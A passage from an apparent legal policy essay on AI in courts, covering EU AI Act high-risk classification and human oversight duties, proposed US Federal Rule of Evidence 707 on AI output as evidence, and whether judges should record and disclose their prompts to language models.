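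Systems that do not materially influence the outcome, such as those that only classify documents, can be exempt from high-risk classification, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The European Commission lists a system that drafts small-claims decisions from case data and legal templates as one that is not exempt. Having a judge review each draft would not change this, because human involvement does not affect the classification, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

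The Commission presented draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the guidelines have no formal timetable for adoption and that even the final version will not be binding.

Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The design must help them stay aware of automation bias.

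These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* enacted one in July 2026. For systems on the list that covers courts, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

Article 14 is the only one of these duties aimed directly at automation bias. It could discourage companies from selling courts a tool that shows only a finished answer. But a judge who can override a system may still approve every draft, and scientific opacity limits how well the people overseeing a language model can understand it.

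The classification also depends on what a system is intended for. A general chatbot may therefore fall outside it, even if a judge relies on the chatbot as heavily as on a product made for courts.

### Machine output offered as evidence

No American evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives this example in an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). Rule 702's reliability test covers experts who rely on AI, but it does not clearly apply when a non-expert presents the output.

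Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap by requiring the same proof of reliability when a party offers AI output without an expert witness. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafted the rule, received mixed public comments. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

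Some critics feared that the rule would make it easier to use AI evidence without an expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

In May 2026 the committee revised the draft. A party would have to give notice of AI evidence and ordinarily call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

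Under the committee's draft note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by showing, for instance through validation studies, that its error rate is low. This is the same reasoning as in the comparison with medicine.

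However, the note attributes opacity to machines that have developed the ability to program themselves. Ordinary training is enough to make a language model opaque. A court that took this explanation literally might wrongly conclude that an ordinary chatbot is not opaque.

Proposed Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the advisory committee decided not to seek comments on the new draft and that its parent committee took no action in June. The advisory committee planned to consult technology experts at a meeting scheduled for 15 October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Even in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the rule's earliest possible start date more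 than three years away.

Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating another person's statements, to statements by AI. The officer could not then repeat ChatGPT's conclusion unless an exception applied. The committee thinks hearsay is a poor fit because the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a model. That is a good reason not to rely on the existing rule, but a weaker objection to Bellin's proposal, because it would exclude many of these statements. The harder problem would be deciding which exceptions should admit machine statements as reliable, since courts developed the exceptions for people.

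Either approach would protect juries from impressive but untested output, but would not govern a judge's private use of a chatbot. A brief that quotes ChatGPT on the meaning of "landscaping" would probably also fall outside both approaches, because it would count as legal argument rather than evidence.

### Whether judges should disclose their prompts

Judges in England and Wales have no general duty to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. Parties cannot challenge AI's influence on a judgment if they do not know about it, which is the best argument for making judges record the model, prompt and output. Wingate, for example, explained his clerk's use of AI only after a senator asked.

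A record would also show whether a judge had reworded a question until the model gave an answer the judge liked, and it would still exist if the provider replaced the model before an appeal.

The main argument against disclosure is that judges need privacy to think. A judge may ask a model for the best case against a tenant to test a tentative view in the tenant's favour. That prompt would look like bias if it were published alone. Judges who expected publication might ask only safe questions, or stop using models to find arguments they have overlooked, which is one of the better uses. Losing parties would also search the records for grounds of appeal, much as they might search law clerks' private memos if courts released them.

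Confidentiality is a weaker argument for withholding a judge's AI conversations when the judge uses a personal account. Ho and Martin point out that opting out of training on those conversations does not stop a company from keeping them for abuse reviews or changing its terms later. It would be odd if an AI company could read a judge's tentative thoughts and the appeals court could not. The confidentiality argument would be much stronger for a court-run system with strict contracts.

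The case for disclosure also depends on how an appeals court reviews the decision. American appeals courts generally decide questions of law afresh, so they can correct a misreading of a statute without knowing it came from a model. They defer much more to trial judges on findings of fact and sentencing. If a model's inaccurate summary led a judge to disbelieve a witness, an appeals court might never discover the mistake.

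A sensible compromise would be for judges to keep a confidential record of every substantive use of a model. Before ruling, they would show the parties any answer that bears on a disputed fact, the meaning of a disputed word or a defendant's sentence. If the model only found a precedent, the judge could read and cite the case as usual. An appeals court could inspect the full record if a party raised a serious doubt. Judges would still decide what counted as relevant, and they might not realise how far a model's draft had shaped their view.

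Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when an organisation relies on a listed high-risk AI system to make a decision with legal effects. It gives the person affected a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. Because the right depends on the high-risk classification, it will probably have little effect on courts before December 2027.

Many omissions would not appear in a record of only prompts and outputs. For example, a party would need Claude Fable 5's search log to learn which public comments the agent never opened.
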